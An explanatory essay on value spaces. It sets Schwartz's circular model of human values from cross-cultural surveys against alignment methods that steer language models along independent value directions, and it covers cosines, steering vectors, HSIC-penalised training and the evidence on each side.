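# The geometry of a learned space of human values

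## What a value space is, and five meanings of independence

A value space is a mathematical space in which human values are directions, or in which people, texts or models have positions according to what they prioritise. Psychologists have long computed such spaces from survey answers. Researchers now also compute them from large language models. They look for a direction inside the network that corresponds to a value such as honesty or respect for tradition, then push the model along it. Whoever builds a value space also decides, explicitly or by default, how its directions relate. Tradition and novelty, for example, can be opposite each other, at right angles, or at an angle determined by the data. This choice affects what happens to one value when someone pushes a model towards another.

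### What the questionnaires measure

Psychologists use the word "value" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Most of the survey evidence discussed here draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. His paper *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Security and independence fit this definition, but thirst and a preference for blue ties do not. A value priority is the importance a person gives to one value relative to their other values.

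The Schwartz Value Survey asks people directly about their values. Respondents read a list of abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", each with a short explanation, and pick those that matter most and least to them. Then they rate every term as a guiding principle in their life, from 7 (of supreme importance) through 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to my values). The 1994 version had 56 terms.

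The Portrait Values Questionnaire is less direct. It describes a person, for example "It is important to her to have a good time", and asks respondents how much they resemble her. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the assumption is that people can recognise their values in such a comparison even if they have never put them into abstract words. The questionnaire has versions of 21, 40 and 57 items. The European Social Survey used the 21-item version for its first eleven rounds and replaced it in Round 12 (2025–26) with a 20-item version, which Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. Nearly all the new items are one sentence long, and all are gender-neutral. Researchers cannot directly compare scores from the two versions.

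The World Values Survey covers many more countries but measures each value with fewer items. Its fifth wave included ten items modelled on Schwartz's, one per basic value. *Constraints and Opportunities of 10 Schwartz Value Items in World Values Survey* (Rudnev, 2011) analysed the answers of 60,004 people in 46 countries. A single item can leave out part of a value, as with universalism, which in Schwartz's theory covers tolerance, social justice and nature. The survey's item is only about looking after the environment.

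How high a priority someone gives a value depends on how they rate it relative to other values. Suppose Ana and Ben both give benevolence a 5, but Ana's ratings average 6 across the questionnaire and Ben's average 4. Benevolence is then one point below average for Ana and one point above average for Ben, so the same rating indicates a low priority for her and a high one for him. Researchers therefore often centre the ratings, which here means subtracting each person's average from each of their ratings.

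### Vectors, cosines and steering

A vector is a list of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow. The cosine between two vectors measures how far they point the same way:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where the bottom of the fraction multiplies the two lengths. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle (the vectors are orthogonal), and −1 means opposite directions. Here are four invented people who rate two values:

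| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Each row is a vector with four entries. The cosine between the rows is 48 / 62.9, or 0.76, which makes achievement and benevolence seem positively related. But all the ratings are positive, which by itself raises the cosine. A correlation subtracts each row's average (3 and 4.5 here) before taking the cosine. The rows become (2, 1, −1, −2) and (−1.5, −0.5, 1.5, 0.5), and their cosine is −0.85. People who care more than others about achievement care less than others about benevolence. The relation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on what one subtracts first.

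The table also shows how the two kinds of value space connect. Its rows represent values as directions. Each column represents a person as a point on a plane with achievement on one axis and benevolence on the other, giving (5, 3), (4, 4), (2, 6) and (1, 5). These axes are drawn at right angles by convention, and the conflict between the two values appears instead as the downward slope of the points.

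The best-known map of the second kind is the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), which places each country on two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. *Researchers develop a method for creating maps…* (University of the Philippines, 2026) describes a related method that also maps individual respondents within a country. The method uses principal component analysis, which chooses axes so that positions along them do not correlate. Such axes are independent by construction, so the right angle between them is not a discovery about values.

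In a language model, the numbers are activations, which each layer produces as the model processes text. A layer's list of activations is often a few thousand entries long. A common way to find a direction for benevolence is to run the model on pairs of texts, one that expresses benevolence and one that does not, and average the differences in activations. The result, $v$, can serve as a steering vector. Adding it to the activations, $x' = x + \alpha v$, changes the model's behaviour without retraining, and the multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength.

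Researchers compute a value's vector in different ways. To compare steering methods, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, define a value's direction as the average shift that a method causes in the model's activations. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, instead use the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. They train a separate copy of the model on each value, then subtract the original weights from the copy's weights to get that value's direction. The angle between two values in activation space need not match the angle between them in weight space.

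### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

Two arrows pointing in random directions are almost always close to a right angle in a space with thousands of dimensions, though they seldom are on a sheet of paper. We can rotate the axes so that the first arrow points along the first axis. If the second arrow has length 1, the squares of its *d* coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine between the arrows is the second arrow's first coordinate, so its typical size is 1/√*d*. On paper that is 0.71. For *d* = 4,096, a common width for a language model, it is 1/64, or 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.031 of zero.

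Two unrelated directions will therefore usually have a cosine near zero, so a clearly non-zero cosine is a finding. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a cosine of −0.554 between a model's directions for agreeableness and neuroticism, far beyond chance for any model with thousands of activations per layer. Even small cosines can be informative. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built steering vectors for five traits of an AI agent in a model with 2,048 activations per layer, where chance gives a cosine of about 0.022. The largest cosine between two of the vectors was 0.086, which is nearly a right angle but about four times the chance level.

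The rule assumes that every direction is equally likely, but vectors in real models are less evenly spread. If they occupy only about 100 dimensions, the typical cosine expected by chance rises to 0.1. Vectors extracted from similar prompts may also share a component, which raises the cosines between them. Abootorabi and colleagues remove this component by centring, which means subtracting the average of their 20 value vectors from each one before measuring angles. Shuffling the labels on the texts, extracting vectors from the same model again and measuring their cosines gives a safer baseline than 1/√*d*.

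### Five meanings of "independent"

People who call two values independent can mean at least five things, and different kinds of evidence settle them.

| Claim about two values | What settles it |
|---|---|
| They are uncorrelated across people | Survey answers |
| They are orthogonal as directions | The cosine between two vectors in a stated space |
| They are separately adjustable | An experiment that pushes one and measures the other |
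| They are separable in choice, so that worth adds up value by value | Judgements about combinations of the two |
| They are jointly attainable | The options that the world offers |

Correlation across people is the most familiar of these, but a low correlation can result from how the values were chosen or measured. According to Schwartz, Milton Rokeach, whose value survey came before Schwartz's, picked his 36 values partly because they correlated so little, so the low correlations among them mostly reflect his selection. Random measurement error also weakens correlations. The 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire measures its ten values with an average reliability of 0.57, where 1 would mean no random error. At that reliability, two values with a true correlation of −0.5 would show one of about −0.29. With the 57-item version, whose reliability is 0.77, they would show −0.39. Even values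 with a correlation of exactly zero can be related if the relation is not a straight line. If both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of tradition care about politics, while people in the middle do not, tradition and political engagement can be uncorrelated even though knowing either one gives you information about the other.

Whether two vectors are orthogonal depends on the model and on where in the model they are measured. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the angles between steering vectors for different tones of writing at each layer, and found that the same pair could be almost orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. A claim that two values are orthogonal in a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

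Orthogonal vectors don't guarantee separate control either. Yap's five vectors were nearly orthogonal, yet each of them mainly made the model act on its own more and ask the user less. The persistence vector moved the autonomy measure by 1.29 standard deviations but the persistence measure by only 0.52, and in the wrong direction. This is possible because steering adds a vector at one layer, and later layers can turn different vectors into the same behaviour. These results need caution because most of the vectors act at different layers, which makes the cosines between them hard to interpret, and Yap's measures of autonomy and deference are opposites by definition. The cleanest pair is eagerness to use tools and risk calibration, which both act at layer 21 and have a cosine of −0.065. Steering with the first moved its own measure by 0.62 and the measure of risk-taking by 0.45, so the overlap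 in effects also appears in this fairer comparison, though only in one model and 50 test scenarios.

Steering can also affect mostly one trait when two directions are far from orthogonal. *PERSONA* (2026) found a cosine of 0.601 between a model's directions for nervousness and carelessness, yet steering towards nervousness changed mostly nervousness, with a smaller effect on carelessness. Attempts to make directions orthogonal have had mixed results. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that a training method that makes five personality vectors nearly orthogonal allows separate control of the traits. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* tried strict orthogonality and lost much of the steering effect, because the directions shared something that the model needed. The angle alone clearly does not predict how much steering one trait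 changes another, although these results are for personality traits and values may behave differently.

Two values are separable in choice when more of one adds the same amount of worth whatever the level of the other, so that total worth is a sum, $U = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2)$. Courage and benevolence are not separable in this sense. If a kind act is worth 2 when timid and 4 when bold, and a cruel act is worth −1 when timid and −3 when bold, then boldness adds 2 to the worth of the kind act and subtracts 2 from that of the cruel one. Yet the two values could be uncorrelated across people, with boldness as common among the kind as among the cruel, and a model could have a control for each that leaves the other unchanged.

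Joint attainability depends on the world, and it can fail even when total worth is exactly the sum of the separate values. For example, a student has four free hours. Each hour of study adds one unit of achievement, each hour spent helping a neighbour adds one unit of benevolence, and the worth of the evening is the sum of the two. She cannot have four units of each. Her best options run from (4, 0) to (0, 4) and form a Pareto frontier, the set of attainable outcomes in which one value cannot be increased without reducing another. The severity of the conflict depends on the period considered. Schwartz (2022) points out that people pursue competing values through different acts and at different times, so the student may manage both over a year. A language model answering a single request has less room to do this. Even if it has separate, clean controls for helpfulness and harmlessness, the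 most helpful answer to a question may be harmful.

Much of the disagreement about value spaces comes from confusing these claims with one another. Xu and colleagues make the value vectors statistically independent, hoping that values will then interfere less with one another and that the resulting models will reach better tradeoffs. This argument needs separate evidence that independent vectors reduce interference when the values are controlled, and that reduced interference makes better tradeoffs attainable.

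Abootorabi and colleagues place 20 values 18 degrees apart around a circle, which predicts a cosine of 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for values ten steps apart. This makes 20 of the 190 possible pairs orthogonal, whereas full independence would make all of them orthogonal.

Abootorabi and colleagues argue that a sound value space should reproduce the circle in Schwartz's theory, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. Xu and colleagues argue that each value should have its own independent representation, so that values can be combined freely without interference. The third position is to learn the relations among values afresh from each model or population and steer by those. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) supports this position with evidence that the causal links among values inside language models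 differ from the human ones.

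## The case for a circle: compatible and conflicting values in cross-cultural surveys

Schwartz proposed the circle as an alternative to treating values as independent. Earlier researchers had sorted values into groups and treated each group as a separate dimension. Schwartz objected in 1994 that this left them with no account of how a person's values fit together. He built his theory on Rokeach's suspicion that some kinds of values oppose each other, such as moral values and values of competence. The researchers who followed Rokeach had not pursued the idea.

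### Why one value helps or hinders another

The theory derives its values from three requirements that every society faces: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because people cannot work together for long unless they hold back impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and the need for some autonomy in dealing with others. Because these requirements are universal, Schwartz expects people in every culture to recognise the values.

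Values can conflict or be compatible because acting on one has practical, psychological and social consequences for others. Suppose a man skips his family's religious holiday to go climbing. He can't be in both places, he may find it harder to think of himself as devout, and his relatives resent his absence. In all three ways, his pursuit of stimulation conflicts with tradition. Achievement and power, in contrast, are compatible because someone who seeks personal success is also likely to gain status and authority, which make further success easier, as Schwartz argues in *Basic Human Values*.

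Conflicts between acts should also appear in people's ratings of values, partly because people adapt. According to Schwartz, they usually come to care more about values they can easily attain and less about values they cannot pursue. The exceptions are power and security, which people care about more when they lack them. Someone who builds a life around novelty will find it harder to keep up old customs, and will probably come to care less about them. In a large sample, people who rate stimulation above average should then tend to rate tradition below average. This prediction is about differences between people, so it could hold even if few individuals ever feel torn between the two.

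### The ten values in order

The table goes around the circle from self-direction back to self-direction. The last column gives the motive that each value shares with the next.

| Value | Goal | Motive shared with the next value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Interest in novelty and mastery |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Desire for pleasant arousal |
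| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Satisfaction centred on the self |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Superiority and esteem |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Controlling relationships and resources to reduce uncertainty |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Order and harmony (with conformity); keeping arrangements that give certainty (with tradition) |
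| Conformity, with tradition behind it | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms; respect for inherited customs | Behaviour that supports close relationships (conformity); devotion to one's own group (tradition) |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Concern for others beyond selfish interests |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and nature | Trust in one's own judgement and ease with diversity |

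The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) compare the circle of values to the colour circle, where red blends into orange and people can choose how many colours to name. Two neighbouring values may therefore mix in a survey without contradicting the theory, but mixing between opposing values, such as tradition and stimulation, would contradict it.

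Four higher-order values divide the circle more coarsely. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz also divides the circle into values that mainly concern a person's own interests (power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction) and values that mainly concern relations with others. In another division, he separates values that protect people against anxiety, such as security, from values of growth, such as self-direction.

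Tradition and conformity share one wedge because they have the same broad goal of subordinating oneself to expectations that others impose. Conformity means deferring to people one deals with, such as parents, teachers and bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition means deferring to religious and cultural customs that were fixed long ago. Schwartz puts tradition further from the centre because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the other side. He revised the theory to include this arrangement after tradition appeared outside conformity on his first averaged map of the data.

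### From ratings to a map

The analysis starts with a table of ratings, with one row per respondent and one column per value. A researcher computes the correlation between every pair of columns. Ten values give 45 correlations, and the 56 terms in the Schwartz Value Survey give 1,540, too many to interpret from a list.

Multidimensional scaling turns the correlations into distances and looks for an arrangement of points that reproduces them. One common conversion is

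$$d = \sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

so two values with a correlation of 1 lie on the same spot and two with a correlation of −1 lie 2 units apart. Here are invented correlations among the four higher-order values:

| | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Conservation | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
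| Self-transcendence | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.2 becomes a distance of 1.26, and −0.6 becomes 1.79. Four points with these distances can only form a square. Its corners lie on a circle, with openness opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. The program uses only the correlations, with no theory about values. Turning or flipping the square changes none of the distances, so the horizontal and vertical axes of such a map have no inherent meaning.

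Distances on a flat page can rarely match real correlations exactly, so the program finds the arrangement that fits best. Schwartz's early studies used a version called smallest space analysis, which is designed to preserve only the ranking of the correlations, so that pairs of values with higher correlations are placed closer together.

If the four higher-order values were uncorrelated instead, every pair would be 1.41 apart, and the four points would form a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. Ten uncorrelated values would need nine. A program that plots them in two dimensions will still spread the points out in a roughly round pattern, but in a random order. A round map is therefore weak evidence for Schwartz's theory. The main test is whether the values appear in the predicted order, since ten points can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 different orders, even if rotations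 and mirror images count as the same.

The circle also predicts a pattern in the correlations themselves. Starting from any value, they should fall step by step until the far side of the circle and then rise again. Psychologists call this pattern a circumplex. In its simplest form, the correlation between two values that are an angle θ apart is

$$\rho(\theta) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\cos\theta$$

With β₀ = 0.2 and β₁ = 0.8, the correlation is 0.2 at a right angle and −0.6 on opposite sides, as in the table above. For ten evenly spaced values, the correlations with self-direction would be 0.85, 0.45, −0.05, −0.45 and −0.60 going round to the opposite side, then rise through the same numbers on the way back.

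Opposite values on the map are the least positively correlated, but their correlation need not be negative. With β₀ = 0.7 and β₁ = 0.3, opposites correlate at 0.4, and scaling still produces the same circle, only smaller. Opposites can correlate positively when some people give high ratings to everything, and centring each person's ratings removes much of this effect.

The values don't have to be evenly spaced around the circle. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) distinguishes the strictest kind of circumplex, in which neighbouring values are all the same distance apart, from a quasi-circumplex, in which some gaps can be wider than others. Schwartz's theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them, so it predicts a quasi-circumplex.

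### The first surveys

Schwartz's first large test, *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), covered 20 countries. He averaged the results of 36 samples, weighted equally, and drew one map. Each of the ten values had its own region, every survey term lay in the region of the value it was meant to express, and the regions matched the theory after he moved tradition behind conformity. But averaging removes what is peculiar to one country along with the random noise, so the map could look clean even if many countries didn't fit the theory.

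The 1994 paper deals with this by mapping each of 97 samples separately. The samples came from 44 countries and included 25,863 respondents, most of them schoolteachers or university students. Schwartz scored each map by counting the swaps of neighbouring values needed to put it in the theory's order. For example, if hedonism appeared between self-direction and stimulation, one swap would correct the order. Moving tradition back behind conformity counted as half a swap.

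Ten samples needed no swaps, and the median was 1.7. All but one needed fewer than seven, which is fewer than a random order would usually need (p < 0.05). The exception was a sample of teachers in Taiwan, which needed seven. Samples from Europe and other Western countries fitted somewhat better than those from East Asia and South America, though every region had some close matches. National culture can't explain all the variation, since one sample of Chinese teachers needed 1.5 swaps and another needed 6.

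Openness opposed conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94. Schwartz concluded that these two dimensions are "very nearly universal" but that the precise order of all ten values is not.

Further results suggest that the method could have revealed errors in Schwartz's theory. Schwartz had included terms for a possible eleventh value, spirituality, but dropped it because its terms formed a separate region in only 42% of samples, even under a relaxed criterion. Local researchers also added values they thought the survey had missed. These fell into the existing regions, with one partial exception, a cluster of good-citizenship values among Polish teachers. When Schwartz removed all the terms for one higher-order value, an empty area appeared on the map. He found no large empty areas on the full maps, which suggests that the survey had not left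 out any major kind of value.

Dividing each map into regions still involved a lot of judgement. Researchers drew the boundaries by hand, and they knew what the theory predicted. The surveys also covered only literate populations.

### A statistical test

Schwartz and Boehnke (2004), in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, tested the structure formally instead of judging it by eye. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify in advance which survey items express which value and how the values should correlate, then measure how far the observed correlations depart from those the model implies. Schwartz and Boehnke fixed the correlations among the values to several patterns in turn, including an evenly spaced circle and an unevenly spaced one, and compared how well each fit the data.

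The data came from 10,857 people in 27 countries, divided into two sets of 23 samples to test whether each result replicated. Both sets supported the ten values and the idea that they form a continuum. A modified quasi-circumplex also fitted both sets better than a simple circumplex, which means that the values lie round a circle that is not perfectly regular.

This is better evidence than the hand-drawn maps, because a model can fail a numerical test regardless of what the researcher hopes to see. But Steinmetz and colleagues point out that the study pooled the correlations from its 46 samples, so it could not show whether the circle held in each culture. They sorted 318 correlation matrices into eight clusters and found a good match to the theory in only three.

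### From ten values to nineteen

If values form a continuum, dividing them into ten is arbitrary. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19. It split universalism into tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and protection of nature. It split self-direction into freedom of thought and freedom of action, and also divided power, security, conformity and benevolence into two values each. It left stimulation, hedonism and achievement unchanged.

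The refined theory also adds two values on the borders between higher-order values. Humility, which means recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, lies between conservation and self-transcendence. Face, which means protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation, lies between self-enhancement and conservation. The older survey already included both ideas, with "humble" as a tradition term and "preserving my public image" as a power term. On the 1994 maps, the latter fell in the power region in fewer than two-thirds of the samples and in a neighbouring region in most of the others.

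Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in 10 countries with an experimental questionnaire. Respondents distinguished the 19 values, and the maps largely followed the predicted order. The questionnaire has since gone through several revisions and now has 57 items.

### Forty-nine cultural groups

In the largest test of the refined theory, Schwartz and Cieciuch collected answers to the 57-item questionnaire from 53,472 people between 2017 and 2020. The respondents belonged to 49 cultural groups and used 32 languages. Most groups were convenience samples, meaning researchers recruited whoever was available.

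Schwartz and Cieciuch centred each person's ratings, then pooled the correlations from all 49 groups with equal weight and scaled them. On the resulting map, the 19 values came in exactly the theorised order but were unevenly spaced. Values within the same higher-order value lay closer together, and the two new values filled the widest gaps. Tradition again appeared slightly outside the circle. Societal security, the wish for a safe and stable society, lay somewhat towards the centre because it correlated with universalism more than its position predicted. Schwartz and Cieciuch attribute this to the concern for wider society that both values involve.

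Like the average map of 1992, the pooled order does not describe any particular group. To test each group, Schwartz and Cieciuch made a separate map for it and rotated that map to match the pooled one as closely as possible. They then compared the two maps one dimension at a time using Tucker's phi, the cosine between two lists of coordinates. They counted a value above 0.90 as a match and a value below 0.85 as a clear mismatch.

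| | First dimension: personal against social focus | Second dimension: growth against self-protection |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that matched (of 49) | 49 | 40 |
| Groups that clearly did not match | 0 | 3 (Ecuador, Ghana, Philippines) |
| Average phi | 0.964 | 0.930 |

The first dimension held in every group, while the second was weak or missing in nine. The match on the second dimension was better in more developed countries. It correlated at 0.48 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that development gives people more freedom to choose goals of personal growth, so these goals separate more clearly from goals of self-protection. They also found that people in less developed countries distinguished less between achievement and the two kinds of power, perhaps because fine distinctions among kinds of self-interest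 matter less when resources are scarce.

A high phi means that a group's map has broadly the same layout as the pooled one. Two neighbouring values can still swap places without lowering phi much, so these results don't establish that all 19 values are in the right order in each of the 40 matching groups.

The choice of questionnaire makes a large difference. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite a 2013 analysis by Ronald Fischer, who used the older Schwartz Value Survey to compare 53 samples of teachers with their overall map. The average phi was only 0.525, against 0.953 for the ten-value version of the new test. If the low figure reflected real cultural differences, a new questionnaire should not have removed most of them. It seems more likely that the older survey measured the values with more noise, although repeated revision may also have favoured items that fit the theory. *The Theory of Individual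 Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese version of the new questionnaire consistently measures all 19 values in a sample of 9,590 people aged 11 to 60.

### Shared relations, different priorities

Schwartz claims that the relations among values are nearly universal, not that everyone wants the same things. Two people can disagree about whether tradition matters more than stimulation and both still fit the circle, because each ranks one of the two values high and the other low.

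Likewise, if everyone in a country began to rate tradition one point higher, the country's average rating for tradition would rise, but all its correlations would stay the same.

Individuals' priorities vary a great deal, but *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that most societies rank the values in a similar order on average. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, also found considerable agreement about which values matter most and least. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually rank highest, and power and tradition lowest.

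The 49-group study shows the same ranking, with more agreement about some values than others. In the middle half of the groups, caring for people close to oneself averaged 0.56 to 0.89 points above a person's mean rating. Tradition averaged 0.33 to 0.94 points below it, a range nearly twice as wide. These figures are only a rough guide, because people in two countries may use the same rating scale differently, and Schwartz and Cieciuch's checks did not support directly comparing averages between groups. The checks largely supported comparing correlations, with some doubt about self-enhancement. The questionnaire is therefore better suited to showing that the relations between values are shared than to measuring how far priorities differ.

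### What the circle offers a model builder

The surveys suggest that a learned value space should preserve the relations among values, because they carry useful information. Suppose that tradition and stimulation correlate at −0.5 in some population. If a person is one standard deviation above average on tradition, the best guess is that they are half a standard deviation below average on stimulation. A model that treats the two values as unrelated would predict average stimulation. The correlation is most useful when the model has little information about someone, such as when it must infer a user's priorities from a few remarks.

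The circle also needs few parameters. Treating ten values as independent sets all 45 correlations between them to zero, while learning every relation separately means estimating all 45. A circle describes them with nine angles and one or two numbers for how quickly the correlations fall as the angle between values grows. It therefore needs much less data than learning each relation separately, though it will miss some details, such as the link between societal security and universalism.

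The circle also predicts how values relate to attitudes and behaviour outside the questionnaire. If tradition has the strongest positive correlation with some attitude or behaviour and hedonism the strongest negative one, the correlations for the other values should fall in between, in their order around the circle. Schwartz reports that religiosity usually follows this pattern. In 2002–03, the European Social Survey asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. As Schwartz expected, people who prioritised conformity and tradition agreed less, while those who prioritised hedonism and universalism agreed more. A departure from the expected pattern suggests that a second motive is at work. A developer could apply the same test to a steering vector by pushing a model towards tradition and checking whether its behaviour on the other values changes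 in the order of the circle.

The evidence is against a space that discards the relations between values altogether, but it does not require every relation to appear as an angle between two vectors. A map of people can show a relation in the slope of the points instead. The circle itself contains right angles, because the dimension from openness to conservation is orthogonal to the one from self-enhancement to self-transcendence.

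The evidence also doesn't support exact angles. When Abootorabi and colleagues place 20 values 18 degrees apart, they add an assumption that isn't part of Schwartz's theory. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared their 49 groups with the pooled map, which has the theorised order but takes its distances from the data, rather than with an evenly spaced circle. A model builder could likewise take the order from the theory and let the data set the angles.

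## The case for independent dimensions: separate control and clean combination

A developer can accept all the survey evidence for the circle and still want a value space with independent dimensions. The surveys describe how values vary across people, while a developer usually wants to change one thing about one model. If a hospital finds that its assistant gives in too easily to senior doctors, the hospital wants to make it less deferential without also giving it the taste for novelty that tends to accompany low conformity in people.

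### What independence would make possible

Independent values would be easier to control and to combine. Suppose a company wants to offer five strengths for each of four values. That makes 625 combinations, too many to train a separate model for each. If each value had its own direction and the directions didn't interfere, the company could train just the four directions and add them in whatever proportions a customer chose.

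Independent dimensions would also make it easier to learn what people want. If the answers people prefer are nearly always both more honest and more polite than the ones they reject, no one can tell from the data which quality led people to prefer them. In a regression with two predictors that correlate at *r*, the standard error of each estimated effect is 1/√(1 − *r*²) times what it would be without the correlation. At *r* = 0.9, the standard error is 2.3 times as large, and offsetting that takes about five times as much data.

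Building correlations between values into a model does the most harm to people with unusual combinations of values. If tradition and stimulation correlate at −0.5 and the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, about 28% of people who are one standard deviation above average on tradition are also above average on stimulation. The correlation does little harm as a first guess that the model drops when it learns more about the person, but more harm as part of the control, because every step towards tradition is then also a step away from stimulation. A user who loves both old rituals and new places would have to keep adjusting each setting to undo the effect of the other.

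If a few dimensions capture most of what people value, machines may be able to learn values from a realistic amount of data. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng worked out how many demonstrations are enough for an algorithm to match an expert whose goals depend on *k* features. The number grows in proportion to *k* ln(2*k*/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With δ at 5%, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 180.

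But a space with few dimensions doesn't have to represent values independently. The circle fits ten values into two dimensions by letting them overlap. A concept can also be complex even if it has a single dimension. A model may have one direction for honesty, but a position along it is meaningful only because the rest of the network has already learned to tell honest answers from dishonest ones.

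### Training against dependence

Xu and colleagues, who take each value's vector θᵢ from the change in a model's weights, call their method Multi-Value Alignment. They train the language model LLaMA2-7B on pairs of answers, one of which serves the value better. They use direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. What sets the method apart is a penalty in the quantity that training minimises:

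$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}(\theta_i) + \alpha \sum_{j<i} \mathrm{HSIC}(\theta_i, \theta_j)$$

The first term is small when the model has learned the value, and the second is small when the new vector depends little on the vectors trained before it. The coefficient α sets the weight of the second term.

HSIC is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. To compute it for two quantities, one takes *m* paired samples and builds two tables. Table *K* records how similar the samples of the first quantity are to one another, and table *L* does the same for the second. Then

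$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

where the matrix *H* centres the tables. The result is large if samples that resemble each other in the first quantity also do so in the second, and close to zero if the two are independent. With the Gaussian similarity measure that Xu and colleagues use, HSIC also detects curved relations that a correlation misses.

Each value has only one vector, so the samples must come from within the vectors. A low score means that two sets of weight changes share little statistical structure. It isn't evidence about whether people who care about one value also care about the other.

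Training goes through the values one at a time. The first value has no penalty, and each later one is penalized for dependence on any of the vectors before it. Ten values therefore need only ten training runs, but the penalty restricts how every value after the first can change the weights.

The usual way to combine the vectors is to give them weights that add up to 1, so two equally important values each get half strength. If their vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the combined change has length 0.71. Xu and colleagues instead let each weight vary separately from 0 to 1, so both values can have full strength, for a combined length of 1.41. They call this extrapolation. They test many combinations on validation data and keep the ones on the Pareto frontier.

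The main experiments used Anthropic-HH, which has about 160,000 dialogues with preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and BeaverTails-10k, which has 10,000 pairs with preferences for helpfulness and safety. Separate reward models scored the answers. On both datasets, Multi-Value Alignment reached a better frontier than every method it was compared with, including ordinary merging of separately trained models. GPT-4, used as a judge, also rated its answers higher in most comparisons. When Xu and colleagues added honesty as a third value, the method again did better than ordinary merging in most cases.

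They also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed on Anthropic-HH. Higher scores are better.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither penalty nor extrapolation | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Extrapolation only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement comes from the penalty. Adding it to extrapolation raises helpfulness by 1.00 and harmlessness by 0.27, while adding extrapolation to the penalty raises them by only 0.10 and 0.09. Yet penalty strengths (α) of 1, 10 and 50 gave similar frontiers. Even the weakest penalty may have removed nearly all the dependence, or the penalty may help for some other reason. The table gives only one result for each version, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

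Xu and colleagues also replaced the HSIC penalty with a plain orthogonality constraint. Both versions improved on the original model, but the HSIC version generally reached a better frontier on both datasets. They attribute this to HSIC also removing nonlinear dependence. This seems plausible, because orthogonality is a weak constraint in a space with millions of dimensions. It only requires the dot product of each pair of vectors to be zero, so two vectors can satisfy it and still share a great deal of other structure. The result suggests that making value vectors orthogonal isn't enough to get the full benefit of the method.

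Xu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They split each vector into a useful part and an interfering part, and treat the model's score on a value as a linear function of its weights. But they assume that greater independence makes the interfering part less harmful, which is what the argument needs to prove. The support for the penalty therefore comes from the experiments.

### Keeping later updates away from earlier ones

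Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, impose orthogonality directly. They train a model on one value first, say safety, which changes each weight matrix by some amount Δ*W*. Singular value decomposition then splits this change into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

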